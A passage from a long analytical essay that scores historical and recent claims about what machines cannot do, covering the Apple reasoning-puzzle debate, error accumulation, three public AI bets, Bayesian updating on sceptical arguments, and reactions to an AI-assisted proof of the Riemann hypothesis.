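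The *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a widely shared reply, said that tests should distinguish "reasoning from typing". Alex Lawsen published it and credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. Marcus reported in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that the reply contained several mathematical errors and that Lawsen had meant it as a joke. The distinction is still useful. If a model fails to write the full list of moves, a researcher could test whether it understands the puzzle by asking for a program that prints them, or for the next move from a position halfway through.

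#### Later results

Within weeks, readers of Marcus's essay said that other models had solved the Tower of Hanoi with 8 or 9 discs for them, but these were single attempts that nobody had checked. In July 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles more carefully. When they gave the models only river crossings that have a solution, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs, though the larger boat made these easier than they sound. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still had trouble at about 8 discs, even when they could give the solution a few moves at a time. This supports Apple's claim that those models had a real weakness and not just too little room to write out the answer.

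In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small, non-reasoning LLM to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. For each move, they gave the LLM the current position and a rule for continuing. They ran it repeatedly and accepted a move once it led every other by a set number of votes. The result shows that a system can carry out a very long procedure with an LLM choosing every move. It doesn't show that the LLM could have planned the solution alone, since people had split up the task and supplied the rule.

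### Mistakes that add up

Yann LeCun has argued since 2023 that mistakes doom any system that writes one token after another. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer somewhere from which it can't be correct. Then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. The same formula applies to moves in a puzzle. For the 1,023 moves of the Tower of Hanoi with 10 discs:

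$$0.999^{1023}\approx 0.36\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99^{1023}\approx 0.00003$$

A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would finish without a mistake about 36% of the time. At 99%, it would do so about once in 30,000 attempts.

By the same formula, a mathematician who gets 99.9% of her steps right should complete a proof of 10,000 steps less than once in 20,000 attempts. Mathematicians make mistakes and still complete long proofs. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a colleague found a serious gap in it, and Wiles repaired it the next year with the help of Richard Taylor. The formula leaves out this kind of checking and repair because it assumes that every error is final.

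Correcting mistakes can make a long task far more likely to succeed. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, and a system runs it three times on each move and takes the majority answer. If the mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. The chance of getting all 1,023 moves right rises from 0.003% to about 74%, or about 99% with five votes per move. Voting works less well if the model makes the same mistake every time, but a different kind of check may catch it. Lean, for example, rejects any proof that contains an invalid step, and whoever wrote the proof can then try to repair it.

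LeCun's argument was stronger in 2023, when most LLMs gave their first answer and stopped. An LLM cannot delete a token, but it can write that the last line was wrong and try again, and developers now train reasoning models in a way that rewards this. The argument also depends on errors being independent, which LeCun has called a strong assumption, and errors often occur together. If a model gets 1% of moves wrong, but all its mistakes occur in the 2% of attempts in which it has misunderstood the rules, then the other 98% of its attempts are perfect, however long they are.

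The formula doesn't fit Apple's results either. According to Marcus, Claude solved somewhat under 80% of the puzzles with 7 discs, which take 127 moves. Eight discs take about twice as many, so a constant error rate would roughly square the success rate, to about 60%, but Claude solved almost none. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens by making it always pick the most probable one, and it collapsed at about the same size or sooner. An accumulation of chance errors was therefore not the main cause of the failures with 8 discs.

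### Measurements of an experiment nobody ran

In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (November 2026) fault LLMs for a failure that people would share completely. They argue that an LLM cannot produce valid scientific data beyond a certain boundary. A task lies beyond that boundary if it requires going outside the range of the training examples, using causal reasoning that the model did not learn in training, or having information from after the training data end.

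Researchers built and measured an electrical circuit in which diodes limit the voltage during a short circuit. They also had an LLM write programs to generate readings for the same circuit, once from a few basic figures and once from a full description of the procedure. The generated readings were too perfect. Measured resistance typically differed from voltage divided by current by about 0.006 ohms in the real data, because instruments are noisy, but by only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms in the generated data, which is the computer's rounding error. With the full description, the LLM's data also stayed below 0.3 volts, where the circuit behaves more simply than it did in the experiment.

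A matching test for a human would be to describe the circuit to a physicist in another city and ask her for the readings. She can't supply them, because she hasn't taken any. She could write a simulation, but presenting its results as measurements would be fraud. Nobody can report the results of an experiment that hasn't been run, so this inability doesn't separate LLMs from scientists.

The wrong voltage range is better evidence of a weakness. A competent physicist given the full description might well have simulated the right range and added realistic noise, and asking several to try would test this. Kimuya and colleagues are also right to warn that made-up data can look statistically plausible without telling us anything about the world. But they call the boundary between such data and real measurements a structural feature of models that write one token at a time, and they say human scientists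 are indispensable for crossing it. Scientists cross it by going to the laboratory and switching on the circuit, and an LLM that controls the instruments can get new readings in the same way.

### When a failure is good evidence

A failure is much stronger evidence that machines can't do something if people succeed under matched conditions and the failure persists across different models and wordings. In 2024 several of the Apple researchers published a test that came closer to meeting these conditions than the four puzzles did. They added irrelevant remarks to school maths problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, because the smaller ones still count, but some models subtracted five. Such remarks lowered the scores of all the leading models tested, in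 the worst case by about 65%.

The answers are short, the problems have solutions and the models had no reason to refuse, so the usual excuses for wrong answers don't apply. Most adults would presumably count the small kiwis, though it would be better to test them. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told young schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Of 97 children, 76 calculated an age from the numbers of animals. They had learned that they were expected to use every number in a maths problem, and the models may have picked up the same habit from the same kind of problem.

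The kiwi results were good evidence that the LLMs of 2024 were easier to distract than a careful adult, but weaker evidence about later LLMs, which are harder to fool in this way. Failures at housework have lasted longer. A ten-year-old can clear the table in a kitchen she has never seen, while robots of many designs, from many companies, have failed at such jobs for decades. That is a good reason to expect next year's robot to have trouble too, but it isn't a proof like the one about perceptrons, so it can't show that no robot will ever clear the table.

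## Scoring the historical claims

Anyone can make sceptics look wise or foolish by choosing which claims to quote and when to judge them, so a fair scorer sets rules for both before scoring any claims. Until 1997, a scorer could have counted "no computer will beat the world chess champion" as a success for the sceptics, and could still count "no robot will tidy an unfamiliar kitchen" as one today.

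### The rules

An impossibility claim qualifies if its author published it, gave some reason for it and still gets cited. Fifteen authors or groups get one entry each. Fodor and Pylyshyn are left out because they argued more about what neural networks could explain than about what the networks could do. If someone argued for both a narrow claim and a wide one, the wide one counts, since people usually repeat that one. This is harsh on Dreyfus, whose argument was stronger against handwritten rules than against all digital computers, and on Lovelace, who may never have meant her remark in the strong sense.

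The next step is to find a checkable claim in each argument. Armstrong and colleagues treat an impossibility result as a kind of prediction. The law of conservation of energy, for example, predicts that every perpetual motion machine will fail. They recommend looking for the most reasonable version of an argument that evidence could contradict. They also warn against the old debating tricks of broadening an opponent's claim until it is easy to refute and narrowing one's own until it is impossible to refute.

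Arguments often support weaker predictions than they seem to. For example, Armstrong and colleagues point out that the No Free Lunch theorems allow for a program that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

Armstrong and colleagues also extract predictions from the intuitions behind an argument, as they did with Searle's. They drew "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs" from Lucas's, but it is unclear how much trouble would count as a problem. It seems fairer to score only what follows from the author's own text. This loses some information about Lucas and Searle, but it avoids crediting them with claims they didn't make.

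If an author made several predictions, the most definite one counts, as originally worded. Later explanations don't count, because people tend to remember their old forecasts as better than they were. Dreyfus later said he had never called AI's achievements impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues ignore this because his 1965 article strongly suggests otherwise.

There are three possible results:

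- **Refuted:** a machine within the claim's scope has done what the author said it couldn't.
- **Not refuted:** no machine within the scope has clearly done it.
- **Cannot be scored:** no performance would count against the claim, or nobody can tell which performance would.

Scope matters here. A network with several layers can compute XOR, but this doesn't refute Minsky and Papert, whose theorem is about networks with one. Vague wording is a common problem too. When the funder Open Philanthropy looked into old forecasts that covered ten years or more, it found that many were too imprecise to judge, according to Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*

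Authors also shouldn't score their own claims. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a book with many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, allowing two extra years for each to come true. The volunteers chose "true" or "weakly true" in 42% of their assessments, which Armstrong and colleagues thought impressive for such specific predictions. In reviews that Kurzweil had commissioned, he scored 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

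### Hofstadter on chess

One of the fifteen claims is about chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no. He thought that programs might one day do this, but that they would be generally intelligent and not just chess players. He imagined one turning down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

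Hofstadter offered this as speculation, arguing that great chess draws on the rest of a person's intelligence. No human is a counterexample, since every world champion could also hold a conversation. People have the general intelligence that chess programs lacked, but Hofstadter assumed that winning at chess depends on it.

Ten years later, in 1989, his forecast still looked right. That year the world champion, Garry Kasparov, easily beat Deep Thought, one of the strongest chess programs of the day. In 1997 Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, which couldn't talk about poetry or even play draughts.

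### Fifteen claims

| Author | Date | Scope | Test verdict | Checkable prediction | After ten years | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace (strong reading) | 1843 | Digital computers | Rules out humans | No program will find a mathematical truth unless people already know the steps | Held | Refuted |
| Jefferson | 1949 | All machines | Assumed difference; no performance claim | None | – | Cannot be scored |
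| Bar-Hillel | 1960 | Digital computers | Assumed difference | No program will work out that the toy box was in a playpen | Held | Refuted |
| Lucas | 1961 | Digital computers | Assumed difference | None that would separate machines from people | – | Cannot be scored |
| Minsky and Papert | 1969 | One method | Evidenced difference | No single-layer perceptron will compute XOR | Held | Not refuted (proved) |
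| Dreyfus | 1972 | Digital computers | Assumed difference | No digital computer will handle ambiguous everyday language as people do | Held | Refuted |
| Hofstadter | 1979 | One method | Assumed difference | No program that only plays chess will beat everyone | Held | Refuted |
| Searle | 1980 | Digital computers | Assumed difference; no performance claim | None | – | Cannot be scored |
| Penrose | 1989 | Digital computers | Assumed difference | No computer will match everything that mathematicians can do | Held | Not refuted |
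| Harnad | 1990 | One method | Evidenced difference | No purely symbolic program will pick out the things its words name | Held | Not refuted |
| Bender and Koller | 2020 | One method | Assumed difference | No model trained only to predict text will do simple sums | Due 2030 | Refuted |
| Bender, Gebru and colleagues | 2021 | One method | Assumed difference | A model trained on text will have no model of the world behind its output | Due 2031 | Refuted |
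| van Rooij and colleagues | 2024 | Digital computers | Rules out humans | No system will imitate even one broad human capacity, such as language, slightly better than chance | Due 2034 | Refuted |
| Apple researchers | 2025 | Current systems | Rules out humans | Reasoning models without tools fail on puzzles beyond a modest length | Due 2035 | Not refuted |
| Landgrebe and Smith | 2026 | Digital computers | Assumed difference | Machines will not cope with token sequences absent from their training | Due 2036 | Refuted |

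Some of these scores are debatable. Penrose keeps his partly because he didn't say exactly which mathematical ability computers would lack. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence against the claim that computers couldn't find deep proofs, but mathematicians also decide which problems are worth proving, and in 2026 people still made most of those choices.

The Apple researchers score well because their claim is modest. The models they tested did fail, and better models won't change that result. They wrote only that current methods "may" be running into fundamental barriers, so they made no firm prediction about later models to check. Their verdict comes from the longest puzzles, which most people would fail too.

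The verdict on the parrot paper doesn't cover the popular argument that an LLM "just predicts the next token", which would score worse.

The rule about definite predictions disadvantages three recent entries because each also includes a wider claim that has not clearly failed. Bender and Koller claimed that text alone cannot give understanding, van Rooij and colleagues made a forecast about the next few decades, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is impossible.

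### Counting the results

Machines have refuted eight of the fifteen claims and have not refuted four. The other three cannot be scored. If the three recent entries with wider claims were scored on those claims instead, the number refuted would fall to five.

Ten of the claims are more than ten years old, and seven of those have a checkable prediction. All seven predictions still held after ten years, though Lovelace's could hardly have failed, since nobody had built the engine. Four have since failed: Hofstadter's after 18 years, Bar-Hillel's and Dreyfus's after decades, and Lovelace's in this century.

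Recent predictions have failed much faster. GPT-3 could do sums within months of Bender and Koller's paper, and the Othello network appeared the year after the parrot paper. The other two predictions were already false when published. Less committed observers also saw their evidence go out of date quickly. In 2024, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* picked out the evidence that seemed most damaging to LLMs, including their failures at rearranging blocks, scheduling meetings and solving the visual puzzles of a test called ARC. Eighteen months later, its author found that essentially all of it had stopped being true of leading models within four months.

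Here are the test verdicts against the results:

| Test verdict | Refuted | Not refuted | Cannot be scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules out humans | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Spares humans by an assumed difference | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Spares humans by an evidenced difference | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The claims in the top row failed at the same rate as the others. Two of the three failed, as did six of the other nine that have a score. This makes sense, because the proves-too-much test finds bad arguments, and people can argue badly for true claims.

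Both claims backed by evidence of a difference have held up, but neither was likely to be proved wrong. One is a theorem about a very simple network. The other is nearly true by definition, since a program that receives only symbols has no way to find a horse in a field.

Narrow claims did better than wide ones. Five of the six scored claims about all digital computers have failed, compared with three of the six about one method or the current systems. Hofstadter's claim and those in both of Bender's papers were narrow but still failed, because they were wrong about what the method they discussed could do, and it didn't take a new kind of machine to show this.

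### How much twelve claims can tell us

Suppose that evidence for a relevant difference had nothing to do with whether a claim survived. How often would both of the claims with such evidence survive anyway? There are 66 ways to pick two claims from the twelve that have a score, and six ways to pick two from the four survivors. So the chance is

$$\binom{4}{2}\Big/\binom{12}{2}=\frac{6}{66}=\frac{1}{11}\approx 9\%$$

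A pattern that luck would produce one time in eleven is interesting but weak evidence. The pattern for scope is weaker still, because wide claims would do at least this badly about 27% of the time if scope made no difference.

Even the 9% figure makes the test look better than it should, because hindsight affects the verdicts. In 1979 a fair-minded judge might well have seen evidence, not just an assumption, behind Hofstadter's view that chess needs general intelligence, since every strong chess player in history had it and the programs without it kept losing to masters. If Hofstadter's claim is moved to the "evidenced" row, one of the three claims in that row has failed, and a result at least as good would occur by chance about 24% of the time.

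The calculation also wrongly treats the claims as independent. Penrose revived Lucas's argument, Harnad started from Searle's, and the parrot paper relies on the octopus argument. The refutations have even more in common. Deep Blue refuted Hofstadter's claim, and the other seven refutations all came from neural networks trained to predict the next item in a sequence, some with further training. If that technique had failed, most of the eight refuted claims might still stand, so in this respect the table's twelve claims are closer to two independent observations.

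Fame also distorts the sample. Armstrong and colleagues quote a Boeing engineer as saying that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the 247, which held ten people. People repeat such remarks because they turned out to be ridiculous. Hardly anyone collects dull predictions that held up, such as a programmer's correct warning in 1975 that her company's computer would never understand dictated letters. Searle's argument, by contrast, is famous because nobody has been able to settle the debate about it.

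Finally, a later machine can refute the claim that machines will never do something, but no amount of waiting can confirm it. The number of refuted claims in the table can therefore rise but not fall, and the same list would have made the sceptics look very accurate in 1990.

### The optimists

By contrast, a forecast that machines will some day do everything people do can be confirmed but never refuted. Forecasts with a date are fairer to score because they can turn out wrong whether they predict that machines will do something or that they won't.

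In their 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wanted ten men to spend two months on making machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these in a single summer. The Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon showed at the conference, is weak support for that prediction because they had designed it before they came. Armstrong and colleagues judge the proposal's predictions very wrong.

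They also think it would have looked like the most reliable forecast available. The forecasters knew computers as well as anyone alive and had broken the problem into sensible parts. Computers already did long calculations that only skilled people could do, and nobody yet had good reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be much harder. One warning sign was the machines' small memory. Rochester's IBM 701 had 73,728 bits, about 9 kilobytes, so anyone who expected it to think had to assume that most of what a brain does is unnecessary for thinking.

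Simon's 1957 forecasts about chess and a new theorem had a ten-year deadline. In 1965 Simon added that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". (*Life* magazine also quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky said that the magazine had misquoted him, so this one doesn't count.)

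The list should also include Turing's prediction that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time after five minutes of conversation.

| Forecast | Deadline | At the deadline | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: fools 30% of questioners | About 2000 | Missed | Achieved |
| Dartmouth, 1955: a significant advance in one summer | 1956 | Missed | Achieved |
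| Simon, 1957: world chess champion | 1967 | Missed | Achieved (1997) |
| Simon, 1957: important new theorem | 1967 | Missed | Achieved |
| Simon, 1965: any work a man can do | 1985 | Missed | Not achieved |
| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved | About 1997 | Missed | Disputed |

All six forecasts missed their deadlines, but four have since come true. The older sceptics' seven predictions all held for ten years, but four eventually proved wrong. People in the twentieth century would therefore have done well to trust the sceptics about the next decade, but not about all future decades.

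A larger sample of optimistic forecasts also gives little reason to trust predicted dates. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts disagreed with one another as much as non-experts did. More than a third of the predictions put the event 15 to 25 years ahead, and those that had already failed followed the same pattern. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the forecasters' record "underwhelming". Muehlhauser (2016) studied old forecasts partly because people kept telling him that AI had a history of hype. It does, and it also has a history of being declared a failure too soon.

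Recent optimistic predictions still tend to be too early. Jessica Taylor checks AI predictions every year, and in *2025 in AI predictions* she found that most predictions about 2025 had overestimated progress. Elon Musk, for example, had expected AI to be smarter than any single human by then. Taylor points out a selection effect, since people who make striking forecasts about the next year are usually those who expect dramatic progress. She made the opposite mistake in 2023, when she doubted that models would solve a certain type of word puzzle.

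But the optimists' errors can now be very small. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, the following November. McLau's forecast was less than a year too early, compared with thirty years for Simon's chess forecast, though the model was Anthropic's rather than OpenAI's.

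In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy reasoned that computers should overtake people at proving theorems by 2030, since they had overtaken them at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), mathematicians took this for a joke because it extrapolated from two data points, but the estimate now looks conservative. The mathematicians were right that two data points were a poor basis for a forecast, even though this forecast was good.

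### Three bets

A bet avoids much of the trouble with scoring, because both sides agree beforehand on what will count. Three well-known bets between sceptics and optimists have precise terms.

#### A raven with a key in its mouth

In June 2022 the image generator DALL-E 2 could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when the user wanted it on the fox. Scott Alexander expected a slightly better language model to fix most such mistakes. A commenter, Vitor, replied that the model lacked "an actual internal world model" and that truly solving the problem might be as hard as building full AI. They bet $100, as Alexander recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

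They agreed on five prompts. One was for a picture in the style of stained glass of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. On 1 June 2025 the best available model would get ten attempts at each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

Alexander declared victory after three months. Professional image labellers then judged the pictures and passed only one of the five prompts, partly because a llama had no clear bell on its tail. They passed two in January 2024. On the final day GPT-4o got all five on the first try, and the agreed judge, the writer Gwern, ruled that Alexander had won.

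Gary Marcus accepts the ruling but disputes the conclusion Alexander drew from it. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he objects that the prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them, and that five successes don't amount to mastery. He asked the same model for an image of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and the model failed four times in a row. Marcus predicts that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

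Marcus is right that the bet didn't show mastery. Alexander found a longer prompt that the model got wrong, about a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven. He compared the failure to that of a person who has heard a long description once and must remember it, though he admitted that the prompt stays available to the model the whole time. A painter who could reread the prompt would get it right, so under matched conditions this was a real weakness. But Vitor had bet that the model would fail at the five simpler prompts, and he was wrong.

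#### An economics exam

The economist Bryan Caplan had reasonable grounds for doubting AI. In *AI Bet!*, he estimated that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised, and ChatGPT had just got a D on his labour economics midterm. In January 2023 he bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett $500 that no AI would get A's on at least five of his six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Caplan marks the exams, but Barnett can appeal to another economist.

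Three months later GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, where 60 was enough for an A. He had expected a C that year and a B after three years, and wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that "Base rates have clearly failed me." Barnett also marked GPT-4's answers and gave them an A in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, though he wasn't yet sure the model could win the bet.

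Caplan wondered whether GPT-4 had seen his answers in its training data, so he gave it an exam from a completely new course. It got the highest mark in the class, according to *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. Within three months of making the bet, which runs until 2029, Caplan thought he would probably lose it. He didn't concede, because he thought he had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck.

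#### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The third bet is harder for the optimist to win. On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, listed ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and a panel of judges will decide the outcome. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes four tasks that an ordinary adult might manage, such as following the plot of a new film, and two that need an expert, such as writing a sound legal brief. The other four include writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-quality discoveries with little or no human help.

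If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one of Brundage's. At those odds Brundage needs a chance of winning of at least

$$\frac{20{,}000}{20{,}000+2{,}000}\approx 91\%$$

to break even. Other people were less confident. In January 2025 the 54 forecasters who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him 17%.

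Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor judged this correct and thought AI could perhaps do the reading task. Marcus agreed, and in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* he counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. That is a very good record, but Marcus scored it himself, as Kurzweil did with his 102 out of 108.

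In December 2026 the bet is still open, with about a year to run. Two of the tasks look much more feasible than they did when Marcus and Brundage agreed on them. The first is to turn published proofs into a form that software can check. Claude has now written a proof 17 million lines long in such a form, but the terms require success on twenty papers out of twenty, from different areas of mathematics. The second is the Nobel-quality discovery. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is surely important enough, but the judges would have to decide whether Alpöge's guidance counted as little human involvement, and whether a mathematical proof counts as a scientific discovery.

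Brundage loses the bet if he loses on three tasks, so the books and screenplays matter a great deal, and their quality is largely a matter of taste. He has one advantage, which is that the two men left out everything that needs a body, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because they didn't want the result to depend on progress in hardware.

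## Weighing a sceptical claim made today

Marcus and Brundage had to agree on odds before they could bet. A reader can also estimate the probability that a new claim about what machines cannot do is true, then work out how much each argument or experiment should change that estimate.

### Updating a belief about haircuts

Suppose you are 40% sure that in five years robots will still be unable to give a stranger a decent haircut. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so yours are 40 to 60, or 2/3. Write *L* for "the limit lasts" and *E* for a new piece of evidence. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

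$$\frac{P(L\mid E)}{P(\neg L\mid E)}=\frac{P(L)}{P(\neg L)}\times\frac{P(E\mid L)}{P(E\mid \neg L)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more likely you were to see this evidence if the limit lasts than if it doesn't.

A columnist now writes that robots will never cut hair because they only turn motors. A hairdresser's hands also move only because muscles contract, so the same argument would imply that hairdressers can't cut hair either. A columnist could make this argument about any robot, whether or not it was about to succeed, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. Your odds stay at 2/3, which is a probability of 40%.

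It shouldn't fall below 40% either, unless you had already heard the argument and it had raised your estimate to 40%, in which case you should remove its effect and start lower. If the columnist has spent ten years building haircutting robots, her pessimism is also some evidence, however badly she argues for it, because she would probably be more optimistic if the robots were nearly ready.

Next you learn that four companies with different designs have held the same trial every year for five years. Trainee hairdressers pass it after a month's practice, while the robots fail and have hardly improved. You judge that such a run of results had a 60% chance of happening if the limit lasts and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the new odds are

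$$\frac{2}{3}\times 3=2$$

or 2 to 1, which is a belief of about 67%.

The 60% and the 20% are guesses, and the formula can't improve them. But two people who disagree can compare their guesses to see where they differ. A second set of trials with the same ratio would raise the odds to 6 to 1, a probability of 86%, but only if it were independent of the first. If all the robots had the same clumsy hand, the second set would add very little evidence.

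### Sceptics were wrong before

The record of earlier claims is one possible basis for the 40% figure, but past sceptics' mistakes do not by themselves show that sceptics are wrong now.

The fact that sceptics were wrong about aeroplanes is not a good reason to dismiss other sceptical claims, because that argument proves too much. In 1957 someone could have used it to dismiss doubts about Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion within ten years. They could also have used it later to dismiss doubts about his forecast that machines would do any work a man can do by 1985, or about Musk's forecast for 2025, and it works just as well for every perpetual motion machine. In all these cases the doubters were right.

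Dismissing a claim on the record alone amounts to starting at 0%, and Bayes' rule then multiplies zero by the likelihood ratio. This is how four starting beliefs about haircuts would change:

| Starting belief | After the column about motors | After the yearly trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 15% | 15% | 35% |
| 40% | 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 80% | 92% |

No trial could change the view of the person in the top row. The others still disagree after seeing the same evidence, but their views have all shifted in the same direction, and enough further evidence of this kind would bring them close together.

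The record is more useful for choosing among the other rows. Someone might start at 80% because the sceptics' older predictions all held for at least ten years, or at 15% because most of their scored predictions from the 2020s failed almost at once. For a claim about haircuts, a figure nearer 80% seems reasonable, because cutting hair is more like housework, where machines have improved slowly, than like arithmetic or board games. A figure that high would not seem reasonable for a claim about writing software.

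### A question as great as Riemann's

On 26 November 2026, less than a week after the news of the Riemann proof, a fellow researcher told the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström that AI is incapable of genuine creativity. The researcher offered this as the reason nobody had heard of an AI posing a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026) reports the conversation in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* without naming the researcher.

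The unstated premise is that nothing is creative unless it has posed a question of that rank. Almost no human has, so the argument as stated implies that almost no human is creative. It would exclude Wiles, who became famous for answering a question that Fermat had asked, and Shakespeare, who didn't pose mathematical questions at all.

The colleague could reply that humanity as a whole has posed such questions and AI as a whole has not. That is a fairer comparison, but Häggström answers that mathematicians take years to decide that an open problem is a great one, and the best AI models have done independent research-level mathematics for less than a year. Riemann wrote in 1859 that he had put aside the search for a proof after a few brief attempts, because he didn't need one for his immediate purpose. David Hilbert did not include the hypothesis in his famous list of problems for the new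 century until 1900. A question that an AI posed last spring could not be that famous yet, however good it was.

Nobody would have heard of a great question from an AI by November 2026 whether or not AI can pose one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Häggström also accuses the colleague of moving the goalposts. He imagines the same man in a few years, when AI is building a swarm of structures around the Sun, saying that this is simple engineering and that real intelligence would colonise the galaxy. His joke fairly describes a common habit, but a standard can be good even if someone adopts it late. Mathematicians valued questions long before computers existed. In 1867 Georg Cantor, who founded set theory, defended the thesis that in mathematics the art of asking questions is worth more than solving them.

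Häggström had been right about the proof. At a seminar in September 2025, someone asked him whether a human or an AI would settle the Riemann hypothesis, and he predicted that an AI would. But neither that success nor the sceptics' failures show whether he or his colleague is right about creativity.

A narrower claim, that current models ask duller questions than good mathematicians do, might well be true. To test it, researchers could collect questions that people and models posed in the same few months, remove the names, and ask specialists which ones they would spend a year on.

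### Proofs that nobody understands

The Riemann proof also prompted an essay by the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They write that for most of history, proving a theorem required grasping the ideas that make it true. Other mathematicians could share those ideas and, in principle, check the proof without trusting anyone. The magazine's introduction to the essay goes further, presenting a new definition by which a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, and adding that AI "proofs" have met neither requirement.

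If a proof has to be understandable by one person from beginning to end, some of the best-known human proofs don't qualify. The classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, took about a hundred mathematicians several decades and fills more than ten thousand pages. Probably no one has read all of it. Experts announced in the early 1980s that it was finished, but one part had a gap, which two of them closed in 2004 with more than a thousand additional pages.

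The four-colour theorem is a closer parallel. In 1976, long after Heawood found the mistake in Kempe's proof, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem by having a computer check nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. People understand the strategy, but nobody worked through all the cases by hand. Most mathematicians accepted the result, though the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting it changes the meaning of "proof".

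A weaker standard requires only that a person could in principle check every step. The 17 million lines of Lean are a proof by this standard, because someone who checked a line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would finish in about 24 years.

Or the standard could be that people understand the main ideas. Wiles's proof and the proof of the four-colour theorem both meet this standard. The Riemann proof partly meets it, since mathematicians can describe its three main steps but haven't finished explaining them. Once they do, the Lean file will become a proof, even though the file itself will be unchanged. That isn't absurd, since an inscription in a lost script also becomes readable when someone deciphers it, but it means that whether something is a proof depends partly on its readers.

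Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, compares this with what happened to computer programs. Nobody can explain how a neural network picks its chess moves, yet everyone calls it a program because it runs. Hilbert gave mathematicians a similarly formal definition of proof, and they took pride in the certainty it gave them. Nesterov calls that certainty "merely a convenient lie" because he knows of nobody who has submitted an article written strictly in Hilbert's system. The comparison is limited, because people want a chess program to win, but they want a proof to show that a theorem is true and to explain why.

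Lean does the first job at least as well as people do. De Toffoli and Duede themselves say that human proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, and that mathematicians have to trust one another outside their own fields. The Riemann proof has so far done the second job badly, and mathematicians are entitled to be disappointed. The essay lists other complaints that don't depend on any definition, such as that AI companies announced breakthroughs before mathematicians had reviewed them.

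This argument is more about what mathematics is for than what machines can do. Someone who accepts the new definition should be just as sure as everyone else that nobody will find a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. The argument isn't about performance, so it gives no reason to raise or lower a forecast about AI. A claim that AI will not have explained the proof to number theorists' satisfaction by the end of 2028 would be a forecast about performance, but De Toffoli and Duede don't make that claim.

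### Checkable and open-ended work

The claim that most deserves attention came from three researchers who expect AI to keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote that there is a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Writing a proof in Lean is an example of the first kind, and deciding which experiment would settle a question is an example of the second.

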